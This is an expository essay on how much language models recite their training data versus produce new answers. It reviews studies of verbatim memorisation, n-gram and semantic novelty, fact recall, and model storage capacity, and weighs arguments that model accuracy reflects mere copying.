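| Numerator | Denominator | Minimum length | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that GPT-J completes exactly | About 50,000 random passages from the Pile | 50 tokens | At least 1% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Passages that Llama 3.1 70B completes with a probability of at least 0.1% | Random passages from Books3 | 50 tokens | About 0.6% | Cooper and colleagues |
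| Characters in stretches that Llama 3.1 70B completes with a probability of at least 1% | All characters in one book | 50 tokens | 90.89% (*Harry Potter*), 0.38% (*Sandman Slim*) | Cooper and colleagues |
| Characters in strings also found online | All characters written by a 2024 chatbot | 50 characters | 7–15% | Aerni and colleagues |
| Outputs with a long string also found online | All outputs of 2024 chatbots | 100 characters; 1,000 characters | About 2.5%; about 0.01% | Aerni and colleagues |
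| 24 verbatim recitations of the publishers' articles | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Longest reported: 43 words | 0.00012% | OpenAI |

The figures for GPT-J and Llama are shares of training text, and the other figures are shares of output. A chatbot that had memorised every New York Times article could still recite an article in only one of every million conversations, if hardly anyone typed the start of an article and asked for the rest. The 0.6% for Books3 is also consistent with the 90.89% for one novel, because a single book among nearly 200,000 barely changes the average.

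Much of the remaining difference comes from the length of text being matched. Fifty tokens of the Pile average 127 characters, more than twice the 50 characters used for the 7–15% figure. Searching for 50-character matches finds common phrases as well as memorised passages.

The measured rate also depends on which texts are searched for matches. Aerni and colleagues found a match of 1,000 characters in about one output in 10,000, some 80 times the rate in the court sample, even though 1,000 characters is about four times as long as the longest match in the brief. Their prompts and models differed from those in the lawsuit, but they also searched a large part of the web, while OpenAI's expert searched the works of a few publishers. The 0.00012% is therefore not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT recites training text of any kind.

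These counts don't include exam answers of a word or two, so a model could have memorized thousands of them without changing any figure in the table.

### What makes recitation more likely

Carlini and colleagues measured the effects of repetition, model size and the length of the opening. Heavily repeated passages are so rare in the Pile that their random sample contained hardly any, so they built a second sample with 1,000 passages for each combination of length and number of copies. The number of copies ranged from a handful to about 900. The percentages from this sample are far higher than the rate for the Pile as a whole, and only comparisons between those percentages are informative.

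The models rarely recited passages with only a few copies in the training data. The share they could recite rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 would. This fits the results for books, since the training data contains quotations, excerpts and extra copies of a famous novel as well as the book itself. The models also recited some passages with very few copies, so developers cannot prevent all recitation by removing duplicates.

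Larger models also recited more. In the GPT-Neo family, counting GPT-J, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. Larger models are better at predicting any text, so the researchers checked whether that explained the increase by running the same passages through GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's rate did not rise with size, so better prediction cannot explain the increase in GPT-Neo.

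A model's size is a poor predictor of how much of any one book it can repeat. Llama 1 65B scored 25.48% on the Harry Potter novel, while Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly the same size, scored 90.89%. At the strictest minimum that Cooper and colleagues report for *Sandman Slim*, the much smaller Pythia 12B covered slightly more of the book than Llama 3.1 70B did.

A longer opening helps a model recite memorised text because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. In the second sample, the largest model could recite 33% of passages after an opening of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. Cooper and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave Llama 3.1 70B up to 800 tokens of a book, but the gains tapered off, and the model never reproduced large parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. A longer opening made no difference for the novel published after training, which the model could not have memorised.

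These conditions seldom occur together in ordinary use, because few people paste in a page of a widely copied text and ask for the next line. A well-known exam question can meet them more easily, since it may appear on many websites and the examiner gives the model the whole question.

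## What makes an answer new

The case for judging a model by its accuracy depends on most of its output being new, and people use "new" in three senses. An answer is a new string if its exact sequence of words does not occur in the training data. It has a new meaning if no training text expresses the same content, even in different words. It answers a new question if the training data does not contain an answer to that question or to a close variant of it.

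An answer can be new in one sense and old in another. A student who copies an encyclopedia entry and changes every fifth word has written a new string with an old meaning. A calculator that shows 12 has produced a string that appears in millions of documents, even if the sum was new. Most research on the originality of models has measured whether strings are new, because a computer can check this by searching the training data.

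### Counting new word sequences

The usual measure is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that occur nowhere in the training data. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, so "first gig at" is a 3-gram. Novelty is calculated separately for each *n*, and it never falls as *n* grows, because any run that contains a new shorter run is also new.

Suppose a training set held only the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club", and a model trained on it then wrote "Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club". The two sentences differ in one word out of nine.

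| *n* | Runs in the new sentence | Runs containing "show" | n-gram novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Every five-word run in the sentence includes "show", so at that length the whole sentence counts as new. A real training set holds billions of sentences and would contain "show", and probably "first show at the" as well, so novelty would rise more slowly as the runs get longer. Most long runs in human writing are also new by this measure, so a model's novelty figure means little without the same figure for human writing.

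### Models compared with people

In 2023, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues made that comparison for four early models in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* They argued that a model's text is evidence of what it has learned about language only if the text is well formed and not copied. Three of the models were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web text. The researchers gave each model the openings of documents it had not seen and had it continue each one for about 1,000 words, drawing each word or token from the 40 most likely. They used the documents' actual continuations as the human baseline.

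Short runs of words were new less often in the models' text than in human text. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. Fewer than 5% of the models' ten-word runs were copies, yet GPT-2 several times copied a passage of more than 1,000 words from its training data.

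Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with the Pythia models and the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. They built a search index that can look up a run of any length without slowing down as the training set grows. They found almost the opposite pattern. The largest Pythia model's text was slightly more novel than human writing for runs of up to four tokens, and less novel for longer runs.

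| Study | Length of run | New in model text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 2 words | 2–3% | 6% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 3 words | 17–22% | 31% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Merrill and colleagues suggest that their larger models and training set may explain the difference at short lengths. The sampling rule is at least as likely a cause. Merrill and colleagues let their models choose any token in the vocabulary, while McCoy and colleagues limited theirs to the 40 most likely tokens. When McCoy and colleagues removed that limit, their models also produced more new short runs than people did.

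At longer lengths, the result depends on which human text serves as the baseline. Text that the developers held back from the Pile, the collection used for training, is a poor baseline because a quarter of the held-back documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% matched it in full. Compared with this text, Pythia looked more original than people at every length. Merrill and colleagues therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected, and found that Pythia copied more than people do. The baseline in the earlier study may have had the same fault, since it also came from the same collections as the training data, and the Wikipedia training set included 159 formulaic articles about a single annual rowing race.

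The later study has the better baseline. It found that models copy somewhat more long phrases than people do, and that the difference grows with the size of the model. At each token, the researchers measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the Pile. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 4.7 for people and 6.2 for the largest model.

Human authors also differ in how much of their phrasing is new. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) studied self-published Amazon bestsellers, looking for expressions that occur in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such expressions covered 41.6% of the text in bestsellers with substantial AI writing, 37.2% in bestsellers where a detector found none, and 19.1% in books that had won or been nominated for literary awards. The gap between the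 two apparently human groups was about four times the gap between the two groups of bestsellers. If phrase overlap proved that an author had no ability, the same would be true of many human novelists.

### Why a new string proves little

New strings are easy to produce. One substitution gave the Oasis sentence a new five-word string, and a program with a list of synonyms could do the same to every sentence in an encyclopedia. If a model restates a stored answer in different words, searching the training text for those words will find nothing. So although most of a model's output matches no training text, even in the factual prose that overlaps most with the web, its content may still have come from memory.

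Raising the temperature also produces new strings, because the model picks less likely words more often. McCoy and colleagues tried 12 ways of choosing the next word and found that the changes that made text more novel also made it worse, as measured by how well another model could predict it. GPT-2 coined well-formed words such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", but it also described a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml, which is wrong whether or not it appears in the training data.

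In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate individual expressions in 50 passages of fiction from The New Yorker and in passages on the same subjects by language models. The writers marked whether each expression made sense by itself, made sense in context and seemed original. An expression that met all three conditions counted as creative. The researchers then scored its n-gram novelty against trillions of tokens of training text.

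About 91% of the ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions fell short of creative. Most phrases in any story are plain, so a low share of creative ratings is unsurprising. Still, the odds of a creative rating roughly doubled with each standard deviation of novelty. In passages by the two open models in the study, more novel expressions were also less likely to make sense in context, an effect that the human passages did not show. One rejected phrase, from GPT-5, described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The writers also found creativity in familiar words, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a person wrote.

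Exams test for correct answers and rarely for creative ones. The ratings still matter because they show that a string can be new and worthless. An n-gram count doesn't measure quality, so someone has to check that separately.

### Searching for old meanings

A stricter test of originality searches the training data for text similar in meaning to the output, and counts the output as new if there is none to attribute it to. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They called this kind of novelty "un-attributability" in an early version of the paper.

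The method relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text *y* into a list of numbers, φ(*y*), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The novelty of an output is its distance from the nearest document *d* in the training data *C*:

novelty(*y*) = min over *d* in *C* of [1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))]

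A program first retrieves the 100 passages in the training data that are closest to the output. A second, more precise model then compares the output with these passages in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. The researchers divide each similarity score by the median score for human writing of the same kind. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as a typical human text, and a lower number means it is more original.

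They applied this to the SmolLM models, which have at most 1.7 billion weights and fully public training data. They tested the models on school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions, and scored only correct answers to avoid rewarding nonsense. Correct mathematics solutions were closer to the training data than correct answers about misconceptions were. Models with instruction training were generally more original than the same models without it.

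When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a model without instruction training replied that it "is not harmful" and scored 4.88, far closer to the training data than the reference answer. The version with instruction training warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51. The researchers counted both as correct, but a stricter examiner might have failed the second, more original answer because the reference answer says that the gum passes through.

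The measure can also classify an answer as old when the question was new. A solution to a problem about 20 sheep reads much like a solution to a problem about 30 goats, so an embedding model will probably place the two close together, even though neither contains the other's answer. This may partly explain the high mathematics scores, which Davydov and colleagues attribute to the limited number of ways to write out a correct solution.

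### The same behaviour in different code

Researchers can test more exactly whether two texts are equivalent when the texts are computer code, because they can run both. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model had stored what a piece of code does but wrote the code differently. They worked with functions, short named blocks of code that take inputs and return a result.

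The researchers gave a model the first line of a function from its training data, along with up to 250 tokens of context, and let it write the rest. An AI coding agent then prepared ten varied sets of inputs and ran both the original function and the model's version on them. The function counted as functionally memorised if three conditions held:

1. The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
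2. Their texts had little in common, measured by the overlap of short runs of tokens.
3. A reference model, usually an earlier saved version of the same model from before it trained on this code, did not produce a working equivalent.

The third condition serves the same purpose as the unseen passages in Cooper's matched comparison. Reference models wrote working equivalents for up to 6.3% of the functions in one language, either because a competent programmer would write the same thing or because similar code had appeared earlier in their training.

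Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. The researchers had selected functions with distinctive logic that an owner might want to protect, so these rates don't describe code in general. A check for matching text missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code.

In one case the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model wrote a completely restructured function that used the same values and matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model wrote an unrelated one that matched on none. The later training also included other code, so some of the flagged functions may reflect a general improvement in programming. But programming skill would not supply the city values, so the model must have remembered them even though the code it wrote was new.

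Functional memorisation also seems to come from a different kind of repetition. The Python functions that the largest model had memorised in this way had an average of 83 near-equivalents in the training data, which did the same job with different code, but fewer than one near-copy. Functions that it had not memorised in either form averaged 14 near-equivalents. A model trained on dozens of versions of the same logic may learn the logic without learning the text of any one version.

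### Old and new questions

None of these measures compares the question with the training data, yet we need that comparison to judge what a correct answer shows about the model. The question and the answer string can each be old or new, which gives four combinations.

| | Old question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Old string | "Paris", as the capital of France | "12", as the answer to 61,738,452 − 61,738,440 |
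| New string | A textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, reworded throughout | The first proof of a conjecture that nobody had settled |

The string "12" appears throughout the training data, but almost certainly not as the answer to this subtraction. Remembering the string doesn't help the model choose "12" over "11" or "13". The same is true of "B" in a multiple-choice exam, and of "yes", "no" and most other short answers. Dismissing these answers because the strings are old would also mean dismissing a pupil's answer of "12".

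The reworded proof, by contrast, could contain no five-word sequence from the training data and still take its argument from the textbook. An examiner can't tell from a correct answer of this kind whether the model could have found the proof by itself.

Answers in the right-hand column are evidence about whether a model can work something out, however they are worded. One right answer might still be luck, especially in a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and that is a reason to ask many questions. The method doesn't have to be new either. A model that applies a remembered procedure for subtraction to numbers it has never seen together can subtract, in the ordinary sense of the word.

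However, it is easy to misjudge whether a sum is new. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a large training set may well contain most of them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give some reason for caution in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated which components of a model's weights matter across many different texts and which matter for only a few. They then removed the second kind, which recitation relies on heavily, from three layers of OLMo 2 7B and measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

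| Task | Accuracy kept after the removal |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Altering the model barely affected its logical reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all right answers are recitations. Arithmetic declined more than any other task except recitation. In one word problem about sheep, the altered model wrote the same steps as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised machinery that few other tasks use. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A tester who wants the "12" to count should use numbers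 long enough that no web page is likely to have the answer.

### Remembered facts in new words

Factual questions don't fit the table well. If no training text states or implies where Oasis played their first gig, a model can't work it out. The question is therefore either old or unanswerable except by a lucky guess. Unless it is a lucky guess, a correct answer comes from memory, even if its wording is new.

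The complaint that a model "only remembered" the answer is serious for a mathematics problem, but it makes little sense for a question about the name of a club in Manchester, because that question tests memory. Still, the score on such questions is a fair guide to whether the model knows other facts of the same kind only if it learned the tested facts from general reading and not from the answer key.

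Facts in a model's weights are not tied to one wording the way a recited passage is. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They asked about each fact in words close to the article's and in a more natural phrasing. The phrasing made no statistically significant difference across 104 comparisons.

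A model's ability to recall a fact can depend on the direction of the question. A model trained on an article that says Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question ran in the same direction as the article, and 74% when it ran in reverse. With multiple-choice options, the reversed questions were no harder. The models could select the right answer even when they could not produce it, which suggests that they had stored the link but could not always retrieve it.

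The study mainly aimed to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it fails to recall. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They had screened out facts that a reader could guess from the text. The test for whether the model knew a fact was harder. Without seeing the article, the model had to answer four questions about the fact, covering both directions and both phrasings. The model took each question eight times and had to be right in more than half of its gradable answers.

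Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and still failed on 11–12% when they could write out their thinking first. Rare facts were the main difficulty:

| Gemini 3 Pro, without thinking | Facts from the most-read pages | Facts from the least-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled, as a share of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
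| Recalled, as a share of all | 84% | 60% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. If the model had recalled rare facts as reliably as popular ones, it would have known about 80% of them, so failures of recall account for most of the 24-point gap. In smaller models, the problem is storage. The smallest in the study, with one billion weights, had failed to store 85% of the facts.

A plain accuracy score doesn't show whether the model gave a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it couldn't recall it. The score measures how many facts of a certain kind the model can produce under the test's conditions, so changing those conditions can change the score even if the weights stay the same. These figures also come from tests on Wikipedia facts, which are better known than most.

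Time to think is one of the conditions that matter. With it, models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and got at most a fifth of the unstored ones right. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a shorter account of the study, attributes the few successes with unstored facts to guesses or to inference from other facts. Questions answered by inference are the closest a factual test comes to new questions.

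It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model answer a question that has no steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall* using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with or without thinking. They replaced its written thoughts with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, apparently because the extra tokens gave the model more computation before it had to answer.

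Real thoughts helped more than filler. They mostly listed candidate answers and related facts, and seldom contained a chain of logic. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave the answer away and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off, most of the benefit remained. The facts seem to work as reminders, and a wrong final answer was more likely when the thoughts contained an invented fact. A page of visible thinking before a right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned its way there, since on a factual question the thinking may have helped it recall the answer.

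## Whether reciting some texts means that every answer is recited

People who think that a model's right answers are copies usually start from recitation. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's weights hold some passages of its training text.
2. When the model recites one of those passages, the stored text produces the output.
3. The same process produces everything else the model writes.
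4. Therefore every answer is a copy of stored text.

Few critics state the argument this bluntly, though Reisner comes close in a line that Sag quotes: "Large language models don't 'learn'—they copy". The evidence on recitation supports the first premise, and the second needs only a small correction, so the conclusion depends on the third.

### Copying as lossy compression

Reisner's best evidence for general copying is a passage that GPT-4.1 echoed in different words. A character in *A Game of Thrones* glimpses "a pale shape moving through the trees", and GPT-4.1 produced "a pale shape, slipping between the trunks". A search for matching strings would miss this. The Atlantic describes a model as "a huge database of contexts", each with the tokens most likely to follow it, and stresses that these predictions come from particular books and articles. On this account, recitation differs from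 ordinary output only in degree, and the database is detailed enough to give the exact words of a few famous texts.

Reisner calls this lossy compression. A JPEG file holds less data than the original photograph, and software rebuilds an approximation from what is left. A German judge made the same comparison in a ruling against OpenAI over song lyrics.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had already developed the idea further in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which begins with a Xerox photocopier that altered a floor plan. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three. To save space, the photocopier stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and it had used one image for all three labels. The wrong numbers were legible, so readers had no sign of the error.

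Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet and has a server with only 1% of the space needed to store the web. A copy compressed that much could not supply exact quotations, but it could give the gist of most pages. It would fill gaps using what lay on either side, as image software does with a missing pixel. This would explain why chatbots state false facts so fluently. It would also explain why they seem clever, since rewording web pages instead of quoting them makes a program look like a student who has understood the material.

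This version of the argument survives the low recitation rates, because a blurry copy rarely matches the original word for word.

But Chiang accepts that a model can give answers that are not copies. He argues that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could then do sums that were never in the file. Compression that goes far enough can therefore produce a real ability. Chiang thought that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had not got that far. It got almost all two-digit sums right but only 10% of five-digit ones, apparently because it failed to carry the 1. Still, most of the sums it got right appeared nowhere on the web, so he agreed that it had not simply memorised them.

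He also said the comparison would stop applying when models could write text good enough to train new models on. Developers now routinely train models on such text. Microsoft, for example, trained Phi 4 partly on text that other models had written.

Sag replies that "compression" is accurate as a computer science term but misleading in its everyday sense. Training does produce a compact representation of the data, but one could equally call that abstraction or learning, and none of these words specifies how much detail survives. JPEG software discards the same kinds of detail from every photograph, so one sharp picture is good evidence that the others are sharp too. A language model, however, memorises some texts much more fully than others. The model that had memorised nearly all of one Harry Potter novel had kept almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, so reciting one novel is poor evidence that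 a model has memorised another, and even weaker evidence that its answer to a chemistry question is recited.

Sag is writing about copyright, where it matters which works a model has stored. His reply refutes the inference that a model that has memorised some texts has memorised all of them. It does not rule out that the model's other answers come from texts it has stored less exactly.

### What "the same process" means

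In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) accept that extraction is evidence of stored text, but they reject the idea that a model works like a database. The weights hold statistical relationships between tokens, and for some works those relationships are strong enough to regenerate the text.

The third premise is true in the sense that, whatever a model writes, the program computes probabilities from the same weights and picks a token. But that doesn't show that every answer is recited. A phone runs its address book and its calculator on the same chip, and the fact that it can display a saved phone number doesn't mean it had also saved the answer to 61,738,452 − 61,738,440.

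The conclusion requires the stronger claim that stored passages determine every output, as the Dursley sentence determines its own ending. Researchers can test this for a given passage by comparing a model trained on it with one that was not. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) did so with the Pythia models in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, the study behind the Dursley experiment. They continued training two copies of a partly trained model on the same data, but added a set of new passages, repeated at intervals, to one copy's data. That copy learned to recite many of the passages. The other copy, which had never been trained on them, correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens.

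So the second premise needs correcting, because ordinary prediction fills in part of a recited passage.

For the remaining tokens, the researchers transplanted internal values from the copy that knew a passage into the copy that did not, while both processed the same opening. This could make the second copy write the next one or two tokens of the passage, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the transplants that produced the next token still worked when the second copy did that layer's computation with its own weights, which had learned nothing about the passage. Recitation therefore seems to rely heavily on the model's general language ability. This analysis used a model with only 160 million weights, but it suggests that recitation and new answers share a process largely because recitation depends on general ability, which is the reverse of the sceptic's view.

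### Too many prompts for a table

The simplest kind of copying would be a table with a stored reply for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵⁰, or about 10²²⁵, possible prompts of 50 tokens. Dolma, an open training dataset, has three trillion tokens, so it contains at most 3 × 10¹² stretches of that length.

Nearly all of those 10²²⁵ prompts are gibberish, so a fairer comparison counts only sensible ones. Ned Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That would still be more than 300 sensible sentences for each token in Dolma. Two such sentences come to roughly 50 tokens, and there would be 10³⁰ possible pairs, so almost every sensible prompt of that length must be missing from the training data.

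The number of possible prompts rules out a table indexed by exact prompts, but it rules out little else, because one stored reply can serve a thousand wordings of the same question. Many people also ask the same things, rather than choosing at random from all the prompts that make sense.

### Too little room for the text

A system that looks up its answers also needs room to store them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training models on random sequences. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored them. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, using hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights.

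Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of small models, using random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per weight. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies and found about 2 bits per weight when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each one 100 times.

That sensitivity to training is the main criticism of these estimates. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that Morris and colleagues tuned and trained their models too little to reach their full capacity. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", making up to 40,000 passes through the data and searching systematically for the best settings. The width of the smallest model that could learn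 every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. On that evidence, large models could hold far more than earlier studies suggest. However, the result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each entity and relation. That table grew with the number of facts, so the total number of weights rose much faster than the width.

However well a model is trained, a 16-bit weight cannot store more than 16 bits. The table below applies the estimates and this limit to GPT-J, which has six billion weights and was trained on the 825 gigabytes of the Pile. The last column assumes that the Pile would compress as well as a gigabyte of Wikipedia, which Chiang reports has been compressed to a record 115 megabytes. At that rate, the Pile would shrink to about 95 gigabytes.

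| Bits per weight | Room in GPT-J | Share of the Pile as plain text | Share of the Pile if compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 GB | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.5 GB | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 3.6 | 2.7 GB | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 16 (the limit) | 12 GB | 1.5% | 13% |

The plain-text figures can be consistent with a model reciting at least 1% of the Pile, because much of what it recites is the same text many times over, which it needs to store only once. The compressed figures are rough, since the Pile may compress better or worse than Wikipedia, but most of the Pile would not fit even at the 16-bit limit. A model that used all its weights to store text would also have no room for anything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up most of a model's capacity, leaving orders of magnitude less room for arbitrary facts than one would expect from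 the number of weights.

Claims that a model can reproduce all its training data fail because the model is too small to hold it. The Atlantic quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could re-create any of them. At that ratio, a two-megabyte photograph would be compressed to 40 bytes, about enough for a short caption.

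None of this undermines Chiang's argument. His copy of the web is blurry because his imaginary server has only 1% of the space it needs.

### Patchwork and interpolation

A model could still build its answers from stored material without keeping whole texts. It might join fragments from many sources or blend the stored cases closest to the question. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" covers both. The number of possible prompts and the limit on storage don't rule out either one.

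The claim that a model's new answers are patchworks of memorized text is hard to refute because the fragments can be any size. At the level of single words, everything anyone writes is a patchwork. The claim also doesn't explain how the model chooses and orders the fragments. Suppose a model builds an answer from ten fragments and has 1,000 to choose from at each place. Hardly any of the 10³⁰ possible combinations answer the question. If the model regularly finds one that does, something in its weights is selecting and ordering the fragments correctly for a question it has not seen. A test on new questions measures that selection.

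Interpolation can also give right answers to new questions. A system that had stored 245 + 820 = 1,065 and 245 + 822 = 1,067 could get 245 + 821 right by taking the midpoint. The same method doesn't work for identifying primes, since 1,067 lies between the primes 1,063 and 1,069 but equals 11 × 97. Interpolation also fails when a question resembles a famous one but has a different answer, and models often give the stock answer to an altered brainteaser.

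An interpolating system would therefore be reliable on some kinds of question and unreliable on others. Measuring its accuracy on new questions of each kind would show which kinds those are, but calling it an interpolator does not.

### Block's machine and the next answer

Even a system that looked up every answer could have a trustworthy score. Block describes such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After each new sentence from the interrogator, it searches again using the whole exchange so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

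He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play at their level, but his results are no evidence that he can play chess.

Block knew that nobody could build the machine. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, and with 10¹⁵ options for each there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes even the conceptual point, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

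Whichever side is right, the thought experiment is about whether good answers reveal understanding. It gives no reason to doubt that accuracy on some questions predicts accuracy on others. An examiner who put 100 questions to the machine would get 100 sensible replies and expect another to the next question. The examiner would be right, because the table contains a sensible reply to every question.

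An incomplete table of answers gives a misleading score only when the test questions come mainly from the part it covers, as can happen when the test was in the training data. Suppose a table holds the answers to half of all questions of some kind. If the examiner draws 100 of those questions at random, the system will get about 50 right, which is a good forecast of how it will do on the next 100. The chance that all 100 are in the table is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. Jones's method likewise fails when he faces one grandmaster alone instead of two he can play off against each other.

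So to discredit a score, a critic has to show both that the system looks things up and that its stored answers cover the test better than they cover the questions it will get afterwards.

### Memory and generalisation in one network

A network that is able to memorise its training data can still generalise well. In a 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a large set of photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet networks of the same kind, trained on the true labels, were good at recognising new photographs, so they had evidently learned something more general. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on how the field's views have changed, describes this experiment, which upset an older argument that a system able to memorise anything would generalise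 badly. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point on a graph can swing wildly between them, and classical learning theory offered no guarantee that a network with that much freedom would do better.

One explanation is that general patterns are quicker to learn. Every example that shares a pattern pushes the weights in the same direction, while a peculiarity of one example does so only when that example comes up in training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this order in small text models that learn by filling in missing characters. The models first improved on both training text and unseen text, then got worse on unseen text and began to copy the training text. Copying began later when the training set was larger.

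Morris and colleagues report a seemingly opposite order, in which models memorise until they reach capacity and only then start to generalise. But they increased the amount of data, not the length of training. Both results indicate that copying is more likely when a model is trained many times on a small amount of text.

Merullo and colleagues measured both memory and generalisation in a single image network. They gave 10% of its training pictures random labels. They then removed the weight components that mattered for only a few examples, as they also did in OLMo 2 7B.

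| | Before the removal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the false label it had memorised | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Gave the true label for those same pictures | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Correct on new pictures | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The network had memorised most of the false labels and could still classify two-thirds of new pictures correctly. Once the memorised labels were gone, it usually gave the right label for pictures that were only given a wrong one in training, so it already had the general ability while it was still reciting false labels. Memorising did reduce its accuracy, since a network trained without false labels classified 77.2% of new pictures correctly.

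In other circumstances, memorising can help. Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical argument for this in 2020, and the essay illustrates the general idea with penguins. If a network changed its concept of a bird to fit the penguin, it would become worse at recognising other birds. Storing the penguin as an exception avoids this. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the texts language models recite are neither rare nor mislabelled, so Feldman's argument explains why a good learner might need to memorise, but not why it would memorise a bestseller.

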